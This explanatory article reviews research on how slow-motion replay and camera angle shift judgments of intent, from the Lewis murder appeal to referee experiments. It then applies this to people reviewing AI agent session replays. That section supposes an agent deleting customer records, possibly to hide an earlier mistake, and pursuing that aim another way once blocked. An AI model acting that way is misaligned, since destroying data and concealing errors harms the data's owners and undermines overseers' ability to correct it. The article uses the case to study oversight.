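# Slow-Motion Replay and Camera Viewpoint: How Video Presentation Changes Judgments of Intent, and What This Means for Reviewing AI Agents

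## What is a viewer judging when they call an action on video deliberate?

Courts, referees and employers use video to settle what a person did, and often to decide whether the person did it deliberately. A camera records only movement and sound, so viewers have to infer intention from those. Psychologists have tested how much this inference depends on presentation by showing the same event to different groups of people in different ways. Experiments since 1986 have found that the direction of the camera can change how voluntary a suspect's confession looks, and experiments since 2016 suggest that slow motion can make an action look more deliberate, though the results on speed are mixed. People now make the same kind of judgment when they review recordings of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as clicking, typing or running commands.

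In a Philadelphia murder case, a jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Dunkin' Donuts in 2007. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), his lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replay had made a reflex look intentional to the jurors. The appeal court rejected the argument. The lawyer's argument concerned what was in Lewis's mind when the gun went off, which no camera could have recorded.

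### What happened, whether the actor meant it, and how far the actor is to blame

To reach a verdict from footage like that, a juror has to decide what happened, whether the man meant it, and how much blame he deserves. Video is good evidence of what happened because it can show when a hand reached for a gun and which way the gun pointed. It is much weaker evidence of what the man meant, and blame depends on further facts that may not be on screen, such as his reasons.

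*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes an order in which people work through these questions. A person first notices that an event has violated some norm, then decides whether somebody caused it and, if so, whether they caused it intentionally. If the act was intentional, people consider the actor's reasons, and a good enough reason leaves little blame. If it was unintentional, they consider whether the actor should have prevented the event and whether the actor could have. So a deliberate act can be nearly blameless, such as shoving a stranger out of the path of a bus, and an accident can be quite blameworthy, such as hitting a cyclist after months of ignoring worn brakes.

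*Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes an experiment that shows how much the middle judgment affects blame. Seventy-two students read about Joan Edmonds, who dislikes a new colleague, knows that he hates phone calls at home, and decides to ring him at six in the morning. In one version she does so. In the other she dials her mother's number and a switchboard fault connects her to the colleague instead. He is extremely annoyed either way. On a scale from 0 to 7, the students rated her blame for the call at 5.7 when she made it on purpose and 1.5 when it was an accident. Their ratings of her blame for planning the call hardly differed (5.3 against 4.9). A camera in her office would have recorded much the same scene in both versions, a woman at a desk dialling a number and reaching an angry man.

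People do not always make the judgments in that order. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action in folk psychology*, ran four experiments and found that the moral quality of a behaviour strongly influences whether people call it intentional. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a "blame-first" model, in which people decide who is responsible before they decide what was intentional, and the first decision can influence the second. Knobe concluded that ideas of good and bad are part of the everyday concept of intentional action, so a viewer who finds a harmful act more intentional is using the word in its ordinary sense. Malle and Nelson instead treat the influence of blame as a distortion, as when each partner in a quarrelling couple takes everything the other does as malice. Their view is the safer assumption for anyone reviewing footage, because a court that asks about intent wants to know about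 the actor's mind, and the viewer's anger is not evidence of that.

*Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later summary of the 2014 theory, points out that communities also put some pressure the other way by expecting people who blame others to give evidence. A viewer who has to name the evidence for intent separately from the evidence for harm at least has a chance of noticing when there is no evidence for intent.

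### What "deliberate" means in everyday speech and in law

A deliberate, or intentional, action is one that the actor meant to perform, knowing what it was likely to bring about. The concept has several parts. In experiments from 1997, summarised by Malle and Nelson, Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Of the usable answers, 51% mentioned an intention or decision to act, 39% beliefs about the act and its effects, 27% a desire for some outcome, and 23% awareness of what one is doing while doing it.

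The students left out skill, but it also affects whether people call an action intentional. In a pilot study, 141 students read about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Most agreed that he wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally. When he instead hit it twice in a row, 55% said that the first hit was intentional, even though that throw was the same in both stories.

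People apply this concept quite consistently. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the 1997 studies with samples of 46 and 817 people and again found high agreement about which behaviours are intentional, whether or not participants had first received a definition. But when people had to answer yes or no for each of the 20 behaviours in the original study, 13 produced a clear majority and 7 divided them, with between 27% and 63% answering yes. People who share a concept can still disagree about a case when the evidence is thin, and the footage shown to a jury or disciplinary panel is likely to be divisive in this way.

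Suppose a footballer jumps for a high ball and his elbow hits an opponent in the face. If he raised his arm for balance, unaware that anyone was behind him, he meant to lift the arm but hit the opponent by accident. If something brushed his neck and the arm flew up before he had decided anything, the movement was a reflex. Or he may have looked over his shoulder, seen the opponent coming and timed the jump so that his elbow would hit him. The half-second of film in which the elbow meets the face could be identical in all three cases. It also makes little sense to ask whether the action was deliberate without specifying whether "the action" means raising the arm or hitting the opponent.

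Criminal law makes similar distinctions, and a defendant's liability can depend on them. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Murder* statute reserves first-degree murder for intentional killings, which it defines as killing by poison, by lying in wait, or by any other "willful, deliberate and premeditated" killing. A killing during a robbery or certain other felonies is second-degree murder, and all other murder is third-degree. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, excludes liability for reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep because it does not count them as voluntary acts. It does count habitual movements as voluntary, so a driver who changes gear without thinking has still acted. The commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its own penal code explains that involuntary movements are excluded because they involve no effort or determination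 by the defendant.

For voluntary acts, the section of the code that Open Casebook reprints distinguishes four levels of culpability. Roughly, a person acts purposely if they aim at the result, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

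The everyday and legal meanings of "intentional" can differ. Malle and Nelson discuss the English case of Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through another woman's letter box and lit it. Two children died in the fire. Hyam said she had wanted only to frighten their mother into leaving town. Some legal doctrines treat people as intending the natural consequences of their voluntary acts, and by that standard she intended the deaths. Of 20 groups of students who discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she had not killed the children intentionally. A film of her at the letter box would have shown beyond doubt that she lit the fire deliberately, but it would not have settled whether she killed the children intentionally.

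### How viewers read intent from movement

Viewers can't see intent on the screen, so they must infer it from what they can see. The classic demonstration is *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel made a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a woman, and the winner smashes up his own house in a rage after the other two get away. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms, but near the end called the large triangle "he".

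Heider and Simmel compared viewers' answers with the film and worked out which features produced which interpretations. Timing and direction strongly influenced what viewers saw. When the large triangle moved quickly up to the small one and stopped on contact, just as the small one started to move off in the same direction, viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one. Another group of students watched the film backwards, with the shapes in the same positions but the movements in reverse order, and saw the small triangle hit the large one.

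Viewers also inferred motives from context. During the fight, the disc moves into the house. The movement alone doesn't reveal a motive, but of the 14 students in the first group who gave a cause for it, 11 described the disc as hiding or running for shelter. When the large triangle goes in afterwards, viewers said it was pursuing the disc. Heider and Simmel thought viewers inferred this from the next scene, in which the triangle chases the disc around inside. As with the second dart, a later event affected how viewers interpreted an earlier one. Where a clip begins and ends can therefore affect judgments of intent as much as what the clip shows.

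The finding has held up. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested 32 new animations on 66 people, who again described the shapes in social terms without prompting, although some did so much more than others. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) found that the type of movement mattered most, but labels and speed also had effects. Viewers saw more intention in random and simple goal-directed movements when the triangles were called people. They saw less when stick figures moved unnaturally fast. Neither change made a difference when the figures moved as if they were reacting to each other's thoughts, so these cues seem to matter most when the movement itself is uninformative.

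Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features influence what people perceive in social scenes, and that the exact pattern varies between people but is stable for each person.

Another cue is persistence towards a goal through changing means. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews Heider's later argument that this persistence marks intentional action. Romeo will climb or knock down a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings blocked from a magnet just stop. Such persistence is better evidence of purpose than the look of any single movement, but seeing it requires a longer stretch of behaviour than a short clip usually contains.

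### What "bias" can mean when nobody can measure the intent

The 33 students who saw living beings agreed with one another, but they were all wrong, because cardboard cutouts have no intentions. Heider and Simmel were studying how the answers depended on the film and set aside whether they were correct. Most later experiments on video and intent do the same, but their footage shows real people, who did have something in mind, and there is usually no independent way to find out what it was. Miller makes the general point that research on how people explain behaviour is about perceived causes, which need not be the real ones.

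So the word "bias" needs some care. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction, and nobody can calculate that without the true value. The video experiments can measure a difference between groups. Suppose that researchers randomly assign 200 people to two versions of one clip, and 60 of the 100 who see version A call the action deliberate, against 40 of the 100 who see version B. The actor's state of mind cannot have depended on how the recording was later played. The presentation therefore changed the answers, and one version led more people to the wrong answer than the other.

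The experiment alone does not show which version led to more accurate judgments, because version A produced more correct answers if the action was deliberate and version B did if it was a reflex. The experiment also does not establish that ordinary speed or an ordinary camera angle gives the accurate reading. Slow motion might reveal a real detail that viewers miss at full speed, such as a glance at the victim, or it might create a false impression of calm planning. Either effect would raise the share of viewers who answer "deliberate". To separate the two, researchers need footage for which they know the intent some other way, for instance because they told the actors what to do. Even without such footage, the finding that presentation shifts judgments is a reason for concern, because a defendant's conviction should not depend on a playback setting.

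### AI agents and the people who review them

When an AI agent does something harmful, the person investigating may watch a session replay, which is a recording or reconstruction of what the agent did on a screen. A reviewer is anyone who watches a session replay, or any other recording, to judge what happened and why. Suppose an agent assigned to free up space on a company's shared drive deletes a folder of customer records. The deletion may have been an error, because the list of files refreshed just before the click and the click landed on the wrong line. The agent may have been told to delete everything that nobody had opened for a year, and taken the instructions literally. Or it may have been pursuing an aim that nobody had given it, such as removing the traces of an earlier mistake. In all three cases, the replay shows a pointer moving to a folder and the folder disappearing.

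The reviewer needs to know which of these happened because each calls for a different remedy. A misplaced click calls for a change to the software through which the agent sees and uses the screen, and a literal reading calls for better instructions. An unwanted aim is more serious because the agent may pursue it another way once the first is blocked. A reviewer can look for that pattern without deciding whether the agent has a mind. But Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations of them in the terms they use for human behaviour. If viewers see a motive in a cardboard triangle, they can probably see one in a moving pointer. The speed and framing of a replay may push them towards doing so, as they may with footage of people, but this is an inference from experiments on human actors.

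## Does slow motion make an action look more deliberate?

In November 2009, John Lewis went on trial in Philadelphia for killing a police officer. He pleaded guilty to murder and six armed robberies before any witness testified, but the jury still had to decide whether he had meant to kill, which would make the murder first-degree rather than second-degree. His lawyers argued that he had fired in a "panicky reaction" when the officer interrupted the last robbery. A surveillance camera had recorded the shooting, and the prosecution showed jurors the tape both at normal speed and in slow motion.

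### The slowed tape in the Lewis case

Justice McCaffery set out the facts in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Lewis M. Jordan* (2013), when the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled on the appeal. On the morning of 31 October 2007, Lewis, who also went by the name Jordan, was robbing a Dunkin' Donuts when Officer Charles Cassidy opened the front door. The tape carried a digital clock. At 10:30:29, Lewis glanced over his shoulder towards Cassidy. At 10:30:31, after taking two steps towards him, Lewis pointed his gun at him, and Cassidy fell. Both sides treated the interval as two seconds, but because the clock counted whole seconds, it could have been anywhere between one and three.

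The prosecution first played the tape at normal speed, stopping often so that a witness could explain the pictures, and then in slow motion without a break. The jurors saw it at normal speed again during another witness's testimony. They saw it in slow motion again during the closing argument, after the prosecutor reminded them that the crucial part lasted only two seconds. While deliberating, they asked to see the tape once more and watched it at both speeds. Within hours they found Lewis guilty of first-degree murder, and they later sentenced him to death.

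On appeal, Lewis argued that slow motion had stretched the time between Cassidy's appearance and the shot, and so created a "false impression of premeditation". The prosecution answered that the jurors needed to see exactly what Lewis did, because the defence disputed it. The trial judge had written that the slowed tape disproved the claim of panic, since it showed Lewis take two steps, aim at the officer's forehead and fire.

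The Supreme Court sided with the prosecution and adopted a test from an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Hindi*, under which a judge may admit slow-motion video if it is relevant and its value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice. The *Hindi* court had conceded that all slow motion distorts reality in a sense, but suggested that judges could explain to jurors why they were seeing the slowed version, show them normal speed as well, and let the other side comment on any distortion. In Lewis's case, McCaffery pointed out that the jurors had seen both versions and that the prosecutor had repeatedly drawn their attention to the clock. He added that under Pennsylvania law a person can form an intent to kill in a fraction of a second, so how long Lewis had to think did not settle whether he intended to kill.

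That last point is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer the appeal. Jurors who feel that a man had time to think may take that feeling as evidence that he did think, however little time the law requires. The other two points rest on the assumption that people who know the real duration, or who have also watched the tape at normal speed, will correctly adjust for the slow motion. McCaffery cited no experiment to support this assumption.

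Slow motion had a legitimate use at the trial because it could help jurors see two steps and a raised arm, which are easy to miss in two seconds and bear on whether the shot was a reflex. The jurors had other evidence of Lewis's state of mind, including testimony that six days earlier he had threatened to kill people in a pizza shop and fired into the floor. Nobody can tell whether the slowed tape changed the verdict.

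### The experiments on a shooting and a football tackle

Three years after the ruling, the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested the assumption in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016). Caruso told Chicago Booth Review that they first noticed the effect in sports replays, where violent collisions often looked worse in slow motion than in real time. They ran their experiments online with members of the public. Four experiments with 1,610 people tested whether slow motion changes judgments of intent, and four more with 2,737 people tested whether showing both speeds prevents that change.

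In the first experiment, people imagined they were jurors and watched five seconds of real surveillance footage of a robber shooting a shop clerk, in a different case from Lewis's. One group saw it at normal speed. The other saw it slowed by a factor of 2.25, so it lasted a little over 11 seconds. Lewis's lawyer estimated that the two crucial seconds of the Lewis tape had lasted four to six seconds in slow motion, a factor of two to three. McCaffery described that slowing as "not extreme", but a similar amount changed people's answers in the experiment.

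The researchers asked viewers how much time the shooter seemed to have to assess the situation before firing, on a scale from 0 (almost no time at all) to 100 (quite a lot of time). The average rating was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How slow-motion video can sway jurors' decisions*. These ratings measure felt time, the viewer's impression of how much opportunity the shooter had to plan or reconsider, so a viewer can give a high rating while knowing how many seconds passed. Slow-motion viewers were also more likely to conclude that the shooter acted willfully and deliberately and intended to kill. Caruso and his colleagues named this the slow motion intentionality bias.

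Both groups saw the same event from the same camera, so the slowed clip gave viewers longer to look but no extra evidence about the shooter. In a passage reproduced in Temple Law School's *Slow Motion Video* (2024), the researchers argue that the only thing the slower version adds is more time, or an actor who seems to have had more time. They expect this because people's estimates of duration vary with incidental things such as distraction, and because people who know that something may be distorting their judgment often correct for it too little.

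A statistical analysis supported the idea that slow motion affected judgments of intent partly by changing how much time viewers felt the shooter had. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between speeds, because the researchers randomly assigned viewers to a speed but could not assign how much time they felt the shooter had. Viewers who had already decided that the shooter meant to kill might have said he had plenty of time for that reason. The explanation is plausible, and other researchers have proposed additional ones.

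Another experiment replaced the shooting with a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle from a National Football League game. According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, people who saw the slowed replay thought that the tackler was trying harder to strike the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do so, and had more opportunity to avoid it. The tackle is a useful addition because it involves no gun, death or legal vocabulary. A general sense that the tackler had plenty of time could explain the third judgment fairly directly, but the first two concern his aim, and they also increased.

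A further experiment with the shooting video tested one of McCaffery's two assumptions. The clip had a clock on the screen, and the researchers made sure viewers knew how much real time had passed. The difference between the groups shrank but did not disappear. Caruso told Chicago Booth Review that people who had watched in slow motion still felt that the shooter had more time and still saw more intent. So a viewer can know that an event took a few seconds and yet judge it by how long it seemed to take. A clock on the tape and a prosecutor's repeated reminders of it therefore protect somewhat against the bias, but less than the court supposed.

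### How nine points between jurors become a fourfold gap between juries

The result that attracted the most attention came from a simulation based on the first experiment. The researchers repeatedly drew 12 participants who had watched at the same speed and checked whether all 12 had judged the shooting to be first-degree murder. Of the 1,000 juries simulated for each speed, 39 were unanimous at normal speed and 150 in slow motion. The odds of unanimity were slightly more than four times as high in slow motion (150 to 850) as at normal speed (39 to 961).

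The difference between individual viewers was much smaller. If a share *p* of viewers favour a first-degree verdict, the chance that 12 viewers drawn at random all favour it is *p* multiplied by itself 12 times, or *p*¹². Working backwards means taking the twelfth root of each result:

- at normal speed, *p*¹² = 0.039, so *p* is about 0.763
- in slow motion, *p*¹² = 0.150, so *p* is about 0.854

About 76% of individual viewers would have voted for first-degree murder at normal speed, compared with about 85% in slow motion. That is an increase of about nine percentage points, or roughly 12% in relative terms. Chance variation in a simulation of 1,000 juries could move either estimate by a point or two.

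A small difference between individuals grows when 12 of them must all agree. The table uses the same two rates to show how much this growth depends on the voting rule.

| Outcome | Normal speed | Slow motion | Slow motion relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer favours first-degree murder | 76% | 85% | 1.1 times |
| Average number in favour among 12 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 1.1 times |
| At least 10 of 12 in favour | 43% | 75% | 1.7 times |
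| All 12 in favour | 3.9% | 15% | 3.8 times |

On average, then, slow motion led one more juror in twelve to favor the verdict. That could matter greatly to a defendant, because a single holdout can prevent a unanimous verdict. But the "fourfold" figure depends on the unanimity rule as well as on the video. If ten votes were enough, the same change in individual opinion would less than double the share of juries that would return the verdict.

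The simulation also leaves out deliberation. Chicago Booth Review quotes the researchers as saying that slow motion quadrupled the odds that jurors would "begin the deliberation phase ready to convict". Most of the simulated juries were split at that point, at either speed. If a real jury starts with nine in favour and three against, the three may give way or persuade some of the nine, so discussion could shrink or enlarge the difference between the two conditions.

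### What changes when viewers see both speeds

The other four experiments tested McCaffery's remaining assumption, that also seeing the tape at normal speed protects jurors from being misled. Compared with showing the tape only at normal speed, showing it only in slow motion multiplied the odds of a unanimous first-degree verdict by 3.42, and showing it at both speeds multiplied them by 1.55.

These odds are again for simulated juries. If 39 in 1,000 juries were unanimous at normal speed, as in the first experiment, odds 3.42 times as high would give about 122 unanimous juries, and odds 1.55 times as high about 59. Taking twelfth roots converts these rates to individual vote shares of 84% and 79%, compared with 76% for normal speed alone. On this assumption, slow motion by itself shifted individual votes by about eight percentage points, and the combination shifted them by about three.

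On these figures, seeing both speeds removed well over half of the effect, so Caruso's comment in the press release that it "helps a little" seems too pessimistic. The actor's conduct still cannot explain the remaining three points, and the researchers were right to say that the remedy is incomplete. The figure of 1.55 is more relevant to the Lewis trial, where the jurors watched both versions, but it is only a rough guide because they also heard days of testimony and saw the slowed tape several times.

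Many press accounts confused individual jurors with juries. Medical Xpress (2016) applied the threefold figure to individual viewers and reported that people who saw both versions were "just under twice as likely" to vote for first-degree murder. The calculation above puts them about 4% ahead of people who saw normal speed only. The Week's *Slow-motion video 'makes murder juries more likely to convict'* stated that slow motion made a jury three times more likely to convict of first-degree murder, without mentioning that the juries were simulated. IFLScience's *Slowing down video evidence may make jurors more likely to convict* described "a series of mock trials" in which volunteers acted as a jury, but the volunteers answered questions individually and no jury met. The word "convict" can also mislead, because a jury that rejects first-degree murder may still find the defendant guilty of a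 lesser degree of murder, as Lewis's jury could have done. University of Virginia's *Study Video Evidence May Be Misleading* correctly refers to unanimous first-degree verdicts and explains that they come from a statistical simulation.

### How far the results reach

The eight experiments had more than 4,300 participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. But they used only two events, and all the surveillance experiments showed the same shooting, so it is unclear whether the effect would appear with other footage. Adding another thousand viewers would give a more exact estimate of how slow motion affects judgments of that robber, but it would not show how it affects judgments of a man who hesitates before he fires, or one whose hands are out of the picture. About three-quarters of viewers favoured a first-degree verdict even at normal speed, so most people already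 saw the shooting as intentional. The effect might be larger or smaller for footage that divides viewers more evenly.

Unlike the people who usually make such decisions, the participants watched a few seconds of video on their own computers, heard no witnesses and faced no consequences for being wrong. Later experiments with professional referees and other clips have had mixed results.

The researchers also did not know what the robber or the tackler had intended, so they could not say which speed gave the right answer. Their finding about time is better supported, because the event itself lasted equally long for both groups, yet slow motion made viewers feel that the actor had more time to think than he seemed to have at real speed. In the press release, Converse accepted that slow motion can help viewers work out what happened, but he objected to using it to judge intent.

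Courts have only partly taken up that distinction. In May 2016, a few months before the experiments appeared, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court again allowed slow-motion video in a murder case, *Commonwealth v. Cash*. Wecht (2016) agreed with the result but warned that neither this decision nor the one in Lewis's case made such video admissible every time. His main concern was that slowing down a killing can make disturbing images more disturbing. Lewis had raised a separate problem, that slow motion can make a reflex look planned, and a judge who checks only for gore would miss that problem in a bloodless clip.

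A New Jersey appeal court came closer in *State v. Knight* (2023), which Temple Law School discusses. Jurors had repeatedly watched slowed footage of several men walking with a robbery victim. It showed one defendant, Shaquan Knight, only walking behind the others, and he argued that slow motion made his involvement look intentional. His lawyers cited the study by Caruso and his colleagues, which the prosecution called "junk science". The court declined to treat the study as unreliable in itself. It upheld the use of the video because the footage helped jurors identify the men and see where each of them was, but added that the worry about exaggerated intent would probably be greater in a case with a single perpetrator whose intent was in dispute, which was the situation in Lewis's trial.

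The New Jersey court also recommended that the state consider a standard instruction telling jurors that slow motion might subconsciously increase their perception of intent. A lawyer interviewed by ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, had wanted researchers to test whether such a warning works, while the head of a prosecutors' association advised playing the tape at full speed first. A warning may not be enough, since slow motion still affected viewers' judgment in the clock experiment, where they could see the correct duration. But the clock showed only how long the event took, and an instruction that describes the mistake jurors are likely to make might help them more.

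## Does the slow-motion effect hold for experts and for other footage?

Caruso and his colleagues found the slow-motion effect with members of the public and only two events. Football referees are a harder test because they judge fouls for a living and have increasingly had slow-motion replays to judge from since the sport's rule-makers approved video assistant referees in March 2018. Research teams in Belgium and England have each shown elite officials 60 real incidents at two speeds, and reached different conclusions.

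An official gives no card for a careless foul tackle, a yellow card as a caution for a reckless one, and a red card for one made with excessive force. A red card sends the player off for the rest of the match.

### Harsher cards in slow motion

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite referees from five European countries to judge 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee watched half of the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and the researchers swapped the speeds for half of the group. The average clip lasted three seconds at normal speed and twelve in slow motion. The referees saw each clip once and then had ten seconds to decide.

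Two former international referees decided the correct call for each tackle, settling their disagreements with the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's governing body. They thought that 36 of the tackles deserved a yellow card, 18 a red card and 6 no card. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel. The referees being tested agreed with it on 63% of the tackles in slow motion and 61% at normal speed (*p* = 0.11). A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in nine even if speed made no difference.

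Accuracy scores give opposite mistakes the same weight, though. A referee who shows a red card for a yellow-card tackle loses the same mark as one who shows no card. So the researchers also fitted an ordinal regression, a statistical model that ranks the three decisions from lenient to severe and estimates how much each feature of a clip shifts referees' decisions along that scale. Slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 3.7). This corresponds to a coefficient of 0.90 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.21.

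The model's estimates can be turned into the chance that a referee gives a red card for a tackle that deserved a yellow. The boundary between yellow and red lies at 4.66 on the scale. A yellow-card tackle moves the referee 1.84 units towards it, and slow motion adds another 0.90. If *d* is the distance that remains, the chance of a red card is 1 / (1 + *e*ᵈ):

- at normal speed, *d* = 4.66 − 1.84 = 2.82, which gives 5.6%
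- in slow motion, *d* = 4.66 − 1.84 − 0.90 = 1.92, which gives 12.8%

By the same method, the chance of no card falls from 13.4% to 5.9% in slow motion, while the chance of the correct yellow card stays at about 81%. For these tackles, slow motion led to fewer lenient mistakes and more harsh ones, a change that an accuracy score can't show.

Those figures describe a typical referee and clip. The raw percentages are higher, probably because borderline tackles and strict referees raise the average. According to KU Leuven's press release, *Slow motion makes football referees more likely to give a red card* (2017), referees gave a red card for tackles the panel had judged worth a yellow 10% of the time at normal speed and 20% in slow motion.

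Harsher decisions can be more or less accurate, depending on the tackle. By the model's estimates, slow motion raised the chance of a red card for a red-card tackle from 41% to 63%, which brought referees closer to the panel. For tackles that deserved no card, it cut the chance of the correct decision from 49% to 28%. The researchers used three times as many red-card tackles as no-card ones, which favoured any setting that makes referees stricter. With a milder set of tackles, the same shift could have lowered accuracy. This reasoning assumes that slow motion makes referees stricter by the same amount at every level of severity, and the researchers found no reliable evidence against that (*p* = 0.25).

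The panel could watch the tackles at both speeds, so slow motion may have influenced its decisions too. If so, the referees may have moved towards a panel with the same bias. Spitz and colleagues doubt this, partly because accuracy should then have risen in slow motion. But their own model implies that accuracy did rise on the red-card tackles, so the concern about the panel is stronger than they allow.

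An earlier experiment by the same group, published in 2017, used staged fouls filmed from a referee's position on the pitch. Referees of varying experience were more accurate in slow motion (67%) than at normal speed (56%) when deciding whether a foul had occurred and how play should restart. According to the press release, this gain came only at corner kicks, where many players jostle at once and a foul is easy to miss. The accuracy of their card decisions did not change, which fits the later result because decisions can become more severe without changing overall accuracy.

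Neither experiment asked referees whether the player had acted intentionally. Spitz and colleagues suggest that slow motion made the tackler seem to have more time and therefore more intent, as Caruso and colleagues had argued. But referees choosing a card also weigh the speed of the challenge and the danger to the opponent, and a boot landing on an ankle may look worse at quarter speed. The 2018 experiment is good evidence that slow motion can lead experts to punish more severely, but only indirect evidence that it changes how they judge intent.

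### What English officials thought was deliberate

George Mather, a psychologist, and Simon Breivik, who worked for the body that supplies officials to England's top two divisions, studied judgments of intent directly in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (2020). The participants were 80 of the 100 officials in those divisions, including 31 referees and 49 assistant referees. The incidents came from leagues outside England so that nobody would recognise them. The original referees had treated 20 as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences.

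The officials watched two clips of each incident and then judged how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate, and what punishment it deserved. In some trials both clips ran at normal speed, in others both ran at quarter speed, and in the rest one ran at each speed, in either order. Half of the officials saw only wide-angle views and half saw only close ones, which made no detectable difference to their answers.

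They called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time after two slow clips and 56.3% of the time after two normal ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Caruso's group found. The result is still informative, because the reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about seven points lower in slow motion to about two points higher. An overall rise as large as the nine-point difference between individual verdicts in the shooting experiment would fall well outside that interval, although a murder verdict and a judgment about a tackle are different measures.

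Slow motion did not make the officials' punishments more severe overall either (*p* = 0.89), which conflicts more directly with the Belgian result. Its effect depended on the incident. Yellow-card incidents looked less deliberate, lighter and less deserving of punishment in slow motion, while red-card incidents tended to look worse. If speed affected judgments of intent equally for all three kinds of incident, there would be a 0.6% chance of seeing this much variation between them. Mather and Breivik concluded that slow motion sharpens the distinction between moderate and serious offences and may help officials. They suggested that football could relax its limits on when video referees use it.

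Mather and Breivik's data give two reasons to doubt that slow motion helped officials tell serious offences from moderate ones. First, ordinary fouls also tended to score higher in slow motion while yellow-card incidents scored lower, so the gap between those two categories shrank. Second, the officials agreed with a panel of senior referees, who later reviewed the same incidents, 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed. If slow motion had helped, agreement should have risen by more than that. Mather and Breivik also had not predicted the pattern, so it needs a second experiment before anyone bases a rule on it.

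Officials who saw the slow-motion clip before the normal-speed one gave much the same answers about intent and punishment as those who saw them in the reverse order, though they thought the contact was heavier. This is mildly reassuring for a reviewer who worries that a slow replay will keep influencing their judgment after they have seen it. But because both groups watched both speeds, the result does not show that a normal-speed replay cancels the effect of a slow one.

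The main weakness of the experiment is that every clip lasted six seconds, so the quarter-speed clips covered only one and a half seconds of play. Officials who watched at normal speed saw the run-up, the contact and the aftermath, while those who watched in slow motion saw little except the contact. Mather and Breivik chose this format because video referees typically see replays cut in roughly this way, but the two groups therefore saw different evidence as well as different speeds. If a player glanced at his opponent two seconds before his elbow landed, viewers would have a strong reason to think the blow was deliberate, but only the normal-speed clip would show the glance. Losing such moments could have hidden a rise in perceived intent caused by slow motion. The missing seconds might also have contained signs of an accident, in which case the experiment would have exaggerated any rise.

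The Belgian researchers had instead kept the event the same and let the slow clips run four times as long, which gave slow-motion viewers much longer to study each tackle. Both teams therefore changed something else along with speed.

### Small changes of speed and large ones

In a 2024 Italian experiment, 300 people with no special training in judging video watched bus surveillance footage of an assault. A man pushes another passenger towards the exit and punches him as the doors open. The victim falls backwards, hits his head on the edge of the pavement and lies still, and the attacker steps over him and walks off. Five groups of 60 people watched the clip at speeds between 0.88 and 1.12 times normal. At the slowest speed, the 45-second clip lasted about 51 seconds, a slow-motion factor of only 1.14.

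The participants then rated the attacker on scales from 0 to 10 three times, considering him responsible in turn for hitting, harming and killing the victim. Speed had no overall effect on how accountable they held him (*p* = 0.36) or on how much criminal intent they saw (*p* = 0.73). The intent ratings, averaged over the three descriptions, were 6.2 at normal speed and 6.5 at the slowest. However, participants rated the attacker's choice as more severe in the slower versions (*p* = 0.005).

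The effect of speed also depended on the description (an interaction). When participants considered whether the attacker had meant to kill, the average intent rating was 5.9 in the slowest version and 4.9 in the fastest. When they considered whether he had meant to hit the victim, the order reversed, with 6.5 in the slowest version and 7.3 in the fastest. The abstract highlights the first difference and includes a warning that speed and context can substantially affect judgments of responsibility. It omits both the reversal and the lack of any overall effect on accountability or intent, so someone who read only the abstract would think the results were much simpler than they are.

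There are further reasons for caution about the interaction. The paper highlights a difference between the slowest and fastest versions, neither of which is normal speed. Five speeds make ten pairs, so with three descriptions there are 30 possible comparisons for each kind of rating. One or two of those would be expected to fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance alone. The paper also gives two *F* values for the interaction on criminal intent, 2.28 in the text and 3.51 in a table.

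The bus experiment found no overall effect of playback speed on judgments of intent, but this is little evidence about slow motion as courts and referees use it. *Time and video speed perception* (Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which viewers struggled to recognise altered speeds and misjudged the normal speed of a video by up to 12%. The bus experiment stayed within that range, so it is better understood as testing whether a small playback error that nobody notices could change a judgment of intent.

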